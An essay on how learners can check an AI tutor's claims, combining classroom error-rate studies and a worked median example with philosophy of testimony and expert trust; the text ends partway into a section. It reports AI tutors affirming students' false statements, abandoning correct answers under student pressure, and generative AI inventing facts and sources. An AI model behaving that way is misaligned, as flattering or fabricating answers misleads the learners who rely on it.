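# Preserving learners' ability to check their AI tutor's claims

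## What does it mean to check an AI tutor's claim?

An AI tutor is a computer system that explains, asks questions or gives feedback to help someone learn. Most AI tutors now run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write fluently. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites annual surveys in which the share of full-time UK undergraduates using AI tools in any way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026. In an introductory engineering mechanics course at Boston University, the share of students using a language model for coursework at least weekly rose from 37% at the start of the spring 2026 semester to 51% by the end.

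Learners are often novices who lack the subject knowledge to judge a claim on its merits, so they are badly placed to notice when a tutor is wrong. Checking a claim helps protect them from such errors. It means testing the claim in a way that does not rely on the word of the source that made it. The alternative is deference, which means believing the claim because the source says so, without weighing the reasons for it. Nobody can check everything, and philosophers have long argued over when deference is reasonable.

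### Kinds of AI tutor

The oldest AI tutors are rule-based programs, which researchers call intelligent tutoring systems. Experts had to write all the subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, 2026). Such a program compares each step a student enters with a map of valid solutions and shows a fixed message when the step isn't on it. On the British mathematics platform Eedi, a pupil who picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question can get a hint that a person wrote in advance for that mistake. Fixed hints can contain errors, but every pupil sees the same error, and a teacher who finds it can correct it for everyone. However, the software handles only the problems someone has prepared, and *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025) notes that template explanations leave little room for personal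 feedback.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini takes questions on almost any subject and usually gives a complete answer. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion in October 2026. The chatbot writes each reply when the student asks, so no teacher has read the explanation before the student does.

Hint-only tutors sit between these two. They are AI tutors whose makers instruct them to withhold the answer and reply with hints or questions, and they often run on an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT mode that follows written instructions to ask guiding questions and that students can switch off mid-conversation. Anthropic and Google released similar modes for Claude and Gemini the same summer, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with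 new Claude AI features*. The education charity Khan Academy had released its own hint-only tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where many pupils tried to extract answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it gave them questions. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to offer little beyond a hint and encouragement before a student's first attempt, then open automatically once the student gets the problem wrong.

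Learners still need to check a tutor that gives only hints, because hints also contain claims. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded German schoolchildren programming in Scratch, a language of coloured blocks, while a hint-only voice tutor watched their screens. In one hint, the tutor said the "repeat" block was among the blue blocks, when it is among the orange ones. In another, it praised a child's blocks as correctly nested when they were not.

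### One wrong median

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for the median of 2, 9, 5 and 4. The median is the middle value of a sorted list, or the point halfway between the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The tutor answers 7. It averaged 9 and 5, the middle two numbers in the order the student typed them, without sorting the list first. The sorted list is 2, 4, 5, 9, so the median is halfway between 4 and 5, which is 4.5.

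Nothing in the reply looks wrong, and the average of 9 and 5 is indeed 7. A hint-only tutor with the same fault might ask, "Which two numbers are in the middle, 9 and 5? What is halfway between them?" The student would then work out 7 themselves, and might trust it more as a result.

One way to check the tutor's answer is to redo the work by sorting the numbers, finding the middle pair and averaging them. This exposes a wrong answer and also gives the right one, but it demands the most of the student, who has to know the whole method, including the sorting step the tutor skipped. A student who never learned to sort will get 7 again and take the match as confirmation. Checking is somewhat easier when the tutor shows its working. If the reply includes "(9 + 5) / 2 = 7" rather than just "7", the student can go through each step and ask why those two numbers were the right ones to use.

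Consulting an independent source takes less mathematics. The student can read in a textbook that the values must be put in order first, or use a spreadsheet's median function, which returns 4.5. This requires access to the source, enough vocabulary to look up the right thing, and some judgement about which sources to trust. The source must also actually be independent, so a classmate who got the answer from the same chatbot does not provide a second check. Disagreement between two sources shows that something is wrong, but not which one to believe.

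The student can also test a consequence of the claim. No more than half the values in a list can lie below its median, and no more than half above. Three of the four values (2, 4 and 5) lie below 7, so 7 cannot be the median. This test takes a few seconds and doesn't require knowing the procedure for finding a median. It does require understanding what a median is, which a student can lack even after a hundred correct calculations. The test can show that an answer is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. For example, 4.8 passes because it has two values on each side, but it is not the median. Students can run similar tests in other subjects, such as putting a solution back into the equation or running a program on an input whose result they already know.

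### Asking the same tutor again

Many students will ask the tutor "Are you sure?", which is easier than checking the claim independently. The tutor's second answer is weak evidence, since whatever caused any mistake in the first would probably affect the second too.

Asking the tutor the same question again is a weak check, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the tutor answers "7" and the student is 90% confident that this is right. Suppose also that the tutor, when asked again, repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. A second "7" multiplies the odds that 7 is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to roughly 10.7 to 1, and the student's confidence rises from 90% to 91%. A source whose mistakes are unrelated to the tutor's might also confirm right answers 95% of the time, but give the same wrong answer as the tutor only 2% of the time.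 Its agreement would multiply the original odds by 47.5 and raise the student's confidence from 90% to above 99%.

Experiments on models support the worry about repetition. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models gave feedback on single steps in logic proofs. Each model then reviewed its own feedback with access to the expert's solution. When a model had missed an error the first time, it often missed it again.

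A change of answer is also hard to interpret, because models tend to go along with the person they are talking to. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) uses the term "agreeable inaccuracies" for turns in which a tutor affirms a student's false statement. Apostolakis and colleagues tested the opposite case by giving thirteen models a correct solution to a statics problem, along with a message from a simulated student who insisted that it was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems the models had solved unaided, the rate at which they called the correct solution wrong ranged from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash). The study included no version with a neutral question, so pressure may not have caused all of these rejections. Either way, a tutor may well abandon a right answer when a student expresses doubt about it.

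Asking the tutor again can reveal an error. If it gives two different medians for the same list, at least one is wrong. Asking for a way to test the claim is better. If the tutor suggests counting the values on either side of 7, the student can do that and judge the claim by their own count.

### Skill, habit and means

A student who accepts the 7 may lack the skill, the habit, or the means to check it. A student without the skill may not know that sorting comes first or what a median is supposed to divide. A student with the skill but not the habit could have caught the error in ten seconds but didn't think to look. A student with both may still lack the means, which include time, access to other sources, and reasoning the student can see. During a timed quiz, with no book and a tutor that shows only final answers, many capable and careful students would be unable to check.

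The skill, the habit and the means of checking can disappear separately and at different speeds. A student whose tutor has always separated right answers from wrong ones might never develop the skill. The habit could fade during a long run of correct answers, even in someone who would still pass any test of the skill. The means can disappear overnight, when a software update hides the tutor's working or a school stops buying textbooks. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning with AI has these effects, but an experiment that measures only one of them can easily miss a loss in another. For example, a test taken without the AI tutor measures skill but provides almost no information about habit.

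Self-reports can blur the distinction further. At the end of the Boston University course, 84.2% of students agreed that they could evaluate whether an AI-generated solution to a mechanics problem was correct. Their agreement doesn't show whether they had this skill or how often they used it. Among the 23 children Jacobs and colleagues studied, 39.1% thought the tutor's answers were always correct, although all of them had watched a video explaining that it could make mistakes. A child who believes the tutor is always correct has no reason to form a habit of checking, even if the child has the skill to do it.

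Checking is also different from general distrust. If a tutor makes twenty claims and two are false, a student who disbelieves everything avoids both errors but also rejects eighteen true claims. That student has done no more checking than one who believes everything and accepts both errors. A learner wants appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tutor's claims when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Telling the two apart requires some contact with the subject matter.

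Counting only the errors students catch can make blanket rejection look like good judgement. Yasir and colleagues' results show the same problem when models are the judges. Llama 3.3 wrongly approved only about 6% of incorrect logic steps, on a small sample, but it also rejected 91% of the steps that were valid but roundabout.

### How often AI tutors are wrong

In three classroom studies, between about one in 700 and one in six of the AI tutors' messages contained an error, and some other tests have found higher rates. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the tutors had to work with and what the researchers counted as an error.

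*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a low rate of factual errors. In five UK secondary schools, a Google model tuned for teaching drafted 3,617 messages to pupils, and a human tutor read each one before it was sent. The tutors later found five factual errors, or 0.1%. The model had a good deal of help, since it received the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and notes on the likely misconception. The count also covers only drafts that the tutors had edited or rewritten, so it would exclude any error the supervising tutor missed.

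Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave to 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. They found errors in 6.99% of them, even though GPT-4 had the lecturers' correct answers. They counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student as an error, even a mistranslated word. The distribution of the errors is more worrying than the total, because 137 of the 167 faulty pieces concerned answers the student had got wrong. That works out at about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers and under 3% of the feedback on right ones. Some errors were easy to spot, as when GPT-4 marked students down for writing 0.3021 euros where the model answer had 30 cents. Others, which Herklotz and colleagues regard as silent, were fluent but misleading explanations of a statistical concept.

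The highest of the three rates comes from Jacobs and colleagues, who found a central factual error in 17.0% of 1,170 turns by their voice tutor, which ran on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. In the 603 turns that concerned a mistake in the child's program, the tutor missed the mistake 61.5% of the time. In their pilot, where an adult in a quiet room described each problem clearly, it missed only 15.7%. The tasks were the same, so trials under such controlled conditions probably understate how often a tutor will err with real children.

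Judging a student's work seems harder for a model than solving the problem. The seven models in Yasir and colleagues' logic benchmark were nearly perfect at recognising steps on the expected path, yet they approved between 6% and 71% of incorrect steps. Those models, which included GPT-4.1 and o3, are now old. Each also judged steps it had produced itself while playing a student, so it may have missed errors that it was prone to making. Real students' errors could be easier to catch. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, which also used older models, the hints that a language model wrote for a logic tutor were 75% accurate.

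Newer models do better. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that recent models scored close to the maximum on assignment questions from a Python course. In Apostolakis and colleagues' October 2026 tests, the thirteen models found between 90.4% and 100% of the errors that researchers had inserted into student solutions. Those solutions were typeset, and each had a single error, nearly always in the first or second step. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used real tutoring conversations, which are less tidy. Its automated grader judged that four recent chatbots noticed a student's mistake 91.5% to 100% of the time but located it only 72.5% to 78% of the time.

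Accuracy still depends heavily on the model. Thirteen models scored between 64.5% and 97.0% on Apostolakis and colleagues' 200 statics problems. OpenAI made both the best and the worst of them, so a student who knows only which company made a chatbot knows very little about how often it will be wrong.

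## When may a student take a teacher's word?

Students relied on teachers' word long before AI tutors existed, and philosophers developed most of the relevant ideas with human speakers in mind. They use "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another, considered as a source of knowledge, not just statements in court. A pupil who has seen no evidence that blood circulates but believes it because a teacher said so believes it on testimony, as do most adults.

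Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs independent reasons to trust the speaker, drawn from the hearer's own observation, memory and reasoning. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may trust the speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

### Trust that needs reasons

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is the classic reductionist. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he argued that nothing about a report guarantees that it matches the facts. In his view, we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports are usually true, much as we expect better weather in June than in December. Trust should therefore vary with the record, and fall when witnesses contradict each other, have a stake in what they say, hesitate, or insist too forcefully. This account holds testimony to the same standards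 as other evidence and explains why we believe some people more than others.

Hume's account of testimony can justify a learner in rejecting a true claim. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and thinks the prince reasoned justly because he had never known water to freeze. A pupil who hears that a hammer and a feather fall equally fast in a vacuum is in much the same position. Hume allows that very strong testimony can overcome contrary experience, but then the pupil needs good evidence that the teacher is reliable, and a young pupil has had little chance to collect any.

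Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest reductionism. She concedes that nobody could show testimony in general to be reliable without relying on testimony, because every infant acquires a language and a picture of the world through simple trust. She thinks an adult hearer needs only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement on this occasion. On her first, rough definition, a speaker is trustworthy about P if P would be true were the speaker to assert it. The evidence has to concern the speaker. A pupil who already knows that Paris is the capital of France learns nothing about France when the teacher says so, but enough correct statements of that kind build a record that supports trust in statements the pupil cannot yet judge.

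Fricker's best argument is that anyone who speaks a language knows how often a sincere-sounding assertion can turn out false. Someone who believes strangers without any assessment ignores that knowledge. She calls a general right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

However, Fricker's position requires people to be reasonably good at assessing speakers, and they may not be. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, reviews psychological research on how well people detect deception, and concludes that monitoring speakers produces beliefs roughly as reliable as those produced by blind trust. Michaelian is less pessimistic about the research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory. All of this research concerns lying, but most of a teacher's errors are presumably honest. Honest errors are probably a bigger problem for Fricker's position,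 because a teacher who sincerely believes a mistake shows no signs of deception.

### Trust as the default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that trust comes first and experience later limits it. In *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching tendencies in human nature, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. Even great liars, he writes, tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. He argues that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would be weakest in children and grow as they did, but it is strongest in children and weakens with age. Reid adds that children without this natural trust could not be taught, since most people could not find reasons for "the thousandth part of what is told them".

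Later anti-reductionists turned this into a claim about what hearers are entitled to believe. In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady imagined a community whose reports never matched the facts. He argued that an outsider could not work out what their words meant, or even that they were making reports, and concluded that having a language at all requires some link between testimony and truth. Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), a person is entitled to accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge held that this entitlement does not rest on experience, so the hearer needs no evidence about the speaker.

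People seem to follow some such rule in everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives the example of a driver who asks a stranger the way to a petrol station and follows the directions without checking how the stranger knows. But the entry also lists much background evidence that makes this sensible, including the trouble that lying brings, the damage to a speaker's reputation, and the hearer's ability to dismiss wildly implausible claims. A reductionist can cite all of this evidence. The entry excludes experts and people whose jobs require accuracy from its basic cases because hearers have extra reasons to believe them. An older pupil has such reasons to trust a teacher, since the school chose the teacher and examiners or colleagues would probably notice persistent errors.

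The default view has its own difficulties. Reid explains why children believe what they hear, but a natural tendency can still lead people astray. A default also doesn't help a listener choose between two speakers who contradict each other, as Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts*. A single observation can also remove the reason to believe a speaker. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

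Both camps accept that evidence about the speaker matters in such a case, so they disagree less about schools than they seem to. Both would allow a sixteen-year-old to trust a good chemistry teacher after two years in her class. They disagree more about a child on the first day of school.

### What young children can do

A four-year-old cannot say much to justify trusting a teacher. If learning from a teacher requires such a justification, then the child seems to learn nothing by being told, which is hard to believe.

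Goldman suggests that young children may have the kind of evidence reductionists require for trusting what people say. The earliest talk a child hears is mostly about things in plain view, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. The child can see both the object and that the speaker is looking at it. This could be decent evidence that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't insist on the idea, and he notes the objection that babies might already have to assume this to work out what words mean. The evidence also comes from talk about visible things, while teachers soon move on to things the child can't see, such as atoms and ancient Rome.

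Experiments show that children start judging speakers' reliability early. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris had three- and four-year-olds watch two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Children who could say which person had been wrong tended to accept what the other person called the new object, while the rest showed no clear preference. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Koenig and Harris found that four-year-olds preferred a previously accurate speaker to an inaccurate one, but three-year-olds did not. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing.

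Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing Your Informant*, compared children's trust in their own preschool teacher with their trust in a teacher they had never met. At first, the children, aged three to five, trusted their own teacher more. They then watched one of the two teachers misname ordinary objects. When the familiar teacher made the mistakes, the five-year-olds in particular lost trust in her, while the three-year-olds' trust hardly changed.

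These results fit Reid's view that experience limits our trust in others, though it does so earlier than he might have expected. They also show children doing some of the evidence-gathering that reductionists require. But the children could identify the unreliable speaker only because they already knew what a ball or a cup was called. If the material had been entirely new, they would have had no basis for judging.

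Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people of all ages have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some track who is speaking and how competent and well-meaning they seem. Others test what the speaker says against what the hearer already believes. Sperber and colleagues think communication would not have lasted without such safeguards, since speakers could have exploited listeners too easily. The mechanisms may still be inaccurate, and Michaelian's conclusion about lie detection suggests that at least some are weak. Comparing a claim with prior beliefs also works poorly for novices.

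### Relying on experts one cannot check

Older students meet claims they could not check even with much effort. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layperson who believes something because an expert does. The layperson has not done the inquiry behind the belief, lacks the competence to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational, but only if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, for instance because the expert has done the necessary research.

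His main argument is that requiring people to see the evidence for themselves leads to an absurd conclusion. A complex culture knows far more than any member could verify, so the more it discovered, the less rational its members would become. Someone who never deferred to others would also end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who did.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

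In Hardwig's account, a layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert judge them. The main exceptions concern the expert's honesty and motives. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. If experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement where possible.

Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch as saying that a layperson who got to use an observatory and obtained a result that contradicted astronomy could rightly assume the mistake was their own. Students in laboratories make the same assumption. A pupil whose pendulum gives a strange value for gravity should suspect the stopwatch before the textbook. So a check that disagrees with the teacher counts against the teacher only to the extent that the student can do it reliably. Counting how many numbers lie below a proposed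 median leaves far less room for error than timing a pendulum.

Hardwig also holds that an expert's word is evidence that the expert knows the subject, but not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but agrees that laypeople depend on experts. Almassi's version seems better suited to a classroom, because if a teacher's word is evidence for the claim, a student can weigh it against a textbook or a calculation and give it more or less weight.

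Students also differ from the laypeople in Hardwig's examples. A patient who accepts a diagnosis usually has no plan to become a doctor, but a medical student does. Hardwig says that people cannot be intellectually independent everywhere, but can choose where to be. For a student, the obvious place is the subject they are studying. It may be rational for a chemistry student to take a historian's word about the Treaty of Versailles, but a mistake to take every chemical formula on trust.

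### Choosing between two experts

Goldman thinks Hardwig is too quick to call the layperson's reliance on experts blind. A novice who cannot follow the experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman studies the case in which two apparent experts disagree and the novice has no opinions on the subject firm enough to decide between them. He assumes that the novice will remain a novice at least until they have to decide. He then discusses five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

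Suppose one teacher tells a student that glass is a solid, and another says that it is a very slow liquid. The student could listen to them argue. The second teacher says that old church windows are thicker at the bottom because the glass has flowed. The first replies that old methods of making glass left the panes uneven, and that some are thicker at the top. The second has no answer. The student may be unable to verify any of this, but Goldman suggests that a speaker who repeatedly answers an opponent's points, and whose own points go unanswered, shows some sign of greater expertise. He calls this indirect justification, because the student infers something about the speakers instead of judging the claims directly. Such evidence can mislead, because a practised debater who knows less may also reply quickly and smoothly.

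The agreement of other experts is a second kind of evidence. Like a tutor's repeated answer, it counts for less when the second source is not independent of the first, and Goldman shows with a calculation that it can count for nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a teacher would say glass is a solid 90% of the time if it is one and 30% of the time if it is not. Her statement triples the odds and raises a student's confidence from 50% to 75%. Now a colleague agrees with her, but he repeats 80% of what she says and is as likely to repeat her when she is wrong as when she is right. His agreement should leave the student at 75%. Agreement from an equally accurate colleague who had investigated separately would raise the student's confidence to 90%.

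On Goldman's account, a second opinion generally adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first person when that person is right than when they are wrong. Someone who has heard the first teacher's reasons can still give the student extra evidence by looking hard for flaws in them. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions sometimes add evidence. He has a point, since people may show good judgement in whom they copy. If the best students in a school all rely on one teacher, their choice may be evidence that she is reliable, even if they only repeat what she says.

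The novice can also look at credentials and at what other experts say about the two rivals' competence. Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A degree is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less real expertise.

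Evidence of interests and biases is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman reports a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A student can ask whether a tutor gains anything by giving a particular answer. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect, because other experts will repeat it.

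Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. He argues that novices can judge some of an expert's past answers without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a claim they can't check at one time may become checkable later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who can't repair an engine can tell that it now starts. If someone is repeatedly right about such questions, and the questions have many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

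School subjects vary in how often they let students check a teacher's claims. In mathematics and programming, students can often test an answer themselves, and each one that proves right adds a little to the teacher's record. In history or literary criticism, they may never be able to check the answer in the same way. Even in mathematics, a good record on routine equations doesn't show that the teacher is right about a difficult proof, but checking some claims can give students grounds for trusting others they have no time to check. Goldman concludes that the novice's position is often daunting, and that jurors, for example, usually have no chance to look up an expert witness's record.

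### Whether teachers owe students reasons

Goldman and the philosopher of education Harvey Siegel disagree about whether a teacher who gives students no reasons for a claim has done the job. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Goldman argued that the fundamental aim of education is true belief, and that critical thinking matters because it helps students reach the truth. Siegel replied in *Truth, Thinking, Testimony and Trust* (2005) that the ability to judge by reasons is an aim in its own right. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, quotes him as calling both true belief without supporting reasons and well-supported false belief "educationally suboptimal".

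Limited class time supports Goldman's view. Each reason a teacher gives rests on further reasons, so eventually the teacher has to state something the class must simply accept. A teacher who withheld every truth whose justification pupils could not yet follow would teach young children very little.

Standley describes pupils whose teacher has crammed them with answers to a fixed set of questions, and who cannot answer a related one. They are like someone who knows a town's coordinates but not how to get there. The example counts against rote learning, but it doesn't show whether Goldman or Siegel is right. Pupils who understand a method will answer more new questions correctly, so someone who cares only about truth also has a reason to teach it.

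The two views differ in a hypothetical case where a student would hold exactly the same true beliefs for life whether or not the teacher explained anything. On Goldman's view, explaining would then add nothing to education's fundamental aim. Siegel would still think a student who got no explanation had lost something, and elsewhere he has grounded this in the respect that teachers owe students as persons. Real classrooms are never like this, because teachers make mistakes and students forget. A student who has only the conclusion cannot tell when a later teacher gets it wrong. Both views therefore give teachers good reason to explain what they can, and the disagreement matters most where explanation is slow and the teacher is very reliable.

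### What teachers owe in return for trust

Standley thinks that students need knowledge and understanding, sound methods of inquiry, and the character to use those methods. He does not rank these aims, but he thinks they place special obligations on whoever teaches the students. In a comparison he borrows from Sarah Wright, a layperson who reads in a magazine that a new drug stops heartburn may reasonably believe it, but a doctor should look for better evidence first. Teachers likewise have to be more careful than other people about what they believe, partly because they have a captive and suggestible audience. Standley quotes Robert Dearden's view that a teacher's duty to make sure of the truth grows with the immaturity and trust of the learners, which means that teachers should check more when their pupils are less able to.

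The hard case is a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately. Jennifer Lackey uses it to argue that someone whose own beliefs are unreliable can still be a reliable source, since the pupils acquire a true and well-supported belief that the teacher doesn't share. Standley replies that a teacher who has misjudged the evidence herself may be a poor guide to it. She is also trying to make her pupils believe what she thinks is false. Teaching her own view instead would be indoctrination, and telling pupils that she rejects evolution after teaching the evidence for it would suggest that evidence has little to do with belief.

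The strength of this reply depends on what teaching is for. Lackey's teacher gives pupils the facts, which is enough if facts are all they need. If they also need to learn how to weigh evidence, her private beliefs become more of a problem, though a conscientious creationist might still explain the fossil record well. Standley argues partly that pupils pick up intellectual habits by watching their teachers, but he acknowledges doubts about how strong that influence is.

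Standley asks only that a teacher be "good enough", which at a minimum means having no settled faults, such as dogmatism or carelessness with evidence, that would get in the way of pupils' learning. He would look for these faults through interviews, references and sample lessons, and would leave most private beliefs alone.

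## Does an AI tutor's word deserve the same trust as a teacher's?

A school can interview a teacher before hiring her and hold her to account if she misleads her pupils, but nobody can hold an AI tutor to account in that way. Many philosophers also doubt that a chatbot can tell people things in the sense that a person can. If they are right, a student who believes a chatbot isn't relying on testimony, and the usual grounds for trusting a teacher may not apply.

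### Whether AI output is testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the view that machines cannot testify. The first is that testifying requires an intention to tell someone something, which a chatbot lacks. The second is that people who testify are responsible for the truth of what they say, whereas we blame the programmer or the user when a computer gives a false result. The third, which many philosophers adopt from Annette Baier, is that people can betray our trust, while machines can only disappoint us.

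In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) calls the output of ChatGPT and talking satnavs "fake testimony". Freiman notes that Fricker had earlier used the term for automated train announcements, while accepting that a passenger who learns that no live person is speaking can still have good grounds to believe the announcement. A chatbot's output could therefore be worth believing even if it isn't testimony.

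The argument from intention is fairly weak. Freiman points out that readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, although she did not write them for the public. Diaries do record what a person believed, whereas a chatbot's output may not express anyone's beliefs. But pupils can also learn from a teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches, like the creationist in Lackey's example. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) thinks the teacher's pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but that they can and should rely on the information she gives them.

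Responsibility is a more serious problem. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, argue that anyone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it with reasons when asked. Others can demand that people meet this duty even when they ignore it. A chatbot will produce reasons on request, often more patiently than a teacher, but it isn't an agent that anyone can hold to the duty. Universities often tell students to take responsibility for the accuracy of AI output. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse because it makes students solely responsible for claims they cannot properly assess.

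*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) goes further and argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong. Suppose a student finds an old thermometer whose maker has gone bankrupt, and it agrees with three good thermometers every day for a month. She has excellent reason to believe its next reading, although nobody accepts responsibility for it. Responsibility matters more as a way of keeping a source accurate, since someone who will be blamed for errors has a motive to find them.

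Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. An AI must have generated it and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other person directly involved. Receiving it must also feel much like hearing or reading a human being's words, which is a matter of degree. A ChatGPT explanation of the median meets all three. A hint that a person wrote in advance for pupils on Eedi does not, because the software only passes on human testimony. The messages that Google's model drafted for Eedi presumably do not qualify either, because human tutors approved them before sending.

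Weng Hong's *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) accepts that AI can testify and considers a special intermediate category unnecessary. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) objects that the category excludes cases it should cover. For example, a student might generate several essays with chatbots and submit one as her own. A professor who recognises it as AI-written may still learn something from it, but the category excludes this case because a human chose the essay. Bell's main complaint is that the label doesn't help anyone decide when to believe the output. Freiman's formal definition of gaining knowledge through AI-testimony adds only the requirement that the claim be true. Taken literally, it would allow a student to gain knowledge from a chatbot's lucky guess.

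Whether AI output counts as testimony matters most to anti-reductionists, who hold that we may believe testimony by default. If it counts, a student may perhaps believe an AI tutor as Burge would let her believe a person; otherwise she needs evidence that the tutor is reliable. Reductionists require such evidence in both cases, so the classification changes little for them. The default is hard to extend to machines anyway. Reid based it on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and a chatbot has at most one learned from text by people who mostly told the truth. It also has no reputation to protect, unlike a stranger giving directions.

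### Treating the tutor as an instrument

A student could instead treat the tutor as an instrument and trust its output as she would a thermometer's, because it has usually been right. This view avoids any dispute about intentions or responsibility. Her belief is justified if she has good evidence that the tutor is accurate on that kind of question, from her own experience or from someone who has tested it.

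An AI tutor's good record in one subject may not carry over to another. A thermometer measures one quantity, so a month of good readings supports the next one, but a tutor answers questions about everything from fractions to the French Revolution. The tutor also gives reasons for its answers, so a student can easily forget to judge it by its record.

Pritchard's deeper objection is that knowledge requires safety, and generative AI is reliable but unsafe. A process is reliable if it usually succeeds, and safe if it could not easily have failed. A parachute that opens 99% of the time might have a flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump, and nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost only because the odds are long is almost certainly right, but doesn't know it. They could know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. Generative AI sometimes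 invents facts and sources, and usually withdraws them as soon as the user objects. Pritchard takes this as a sign that it is indifferent to truth, so even when it is right, it could easily have been wrong. On his view, a student cannot gain knowledge by trusting it, but can by using it and checking what it says.

Pritchard applies his verdict to all generative AI, which is hard to accept because how easily a tutor could have been wrong depends on the question. Suppose one tutor answers 4.5 when asked for the median of 2, 9, 5 and 4, and gives the same answer in a thousand fresh conversations with the question worded in different ways. A second tutor answers 7 in forty of its thousand conversations. Only the second resembles a parachute that nearly fails on every jump, even though it is right 96% of the time. A student who sees one answer can't tell which tutor she has, but someone who ran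 the thousand conversations could tell her.

### Goldman's evidence applied to an AI tutor

Bell recommends that philosophers treat AI like a human testifier unless some known difference prevents it. On this approach, Goldman's advice to novices should also apply to AI, because it concerns whether a source is likely to be right, which doesn't depend on whether the source is sincere. But chatbots differ from people in ways that affect several of Goldman's five kinds of evidence.

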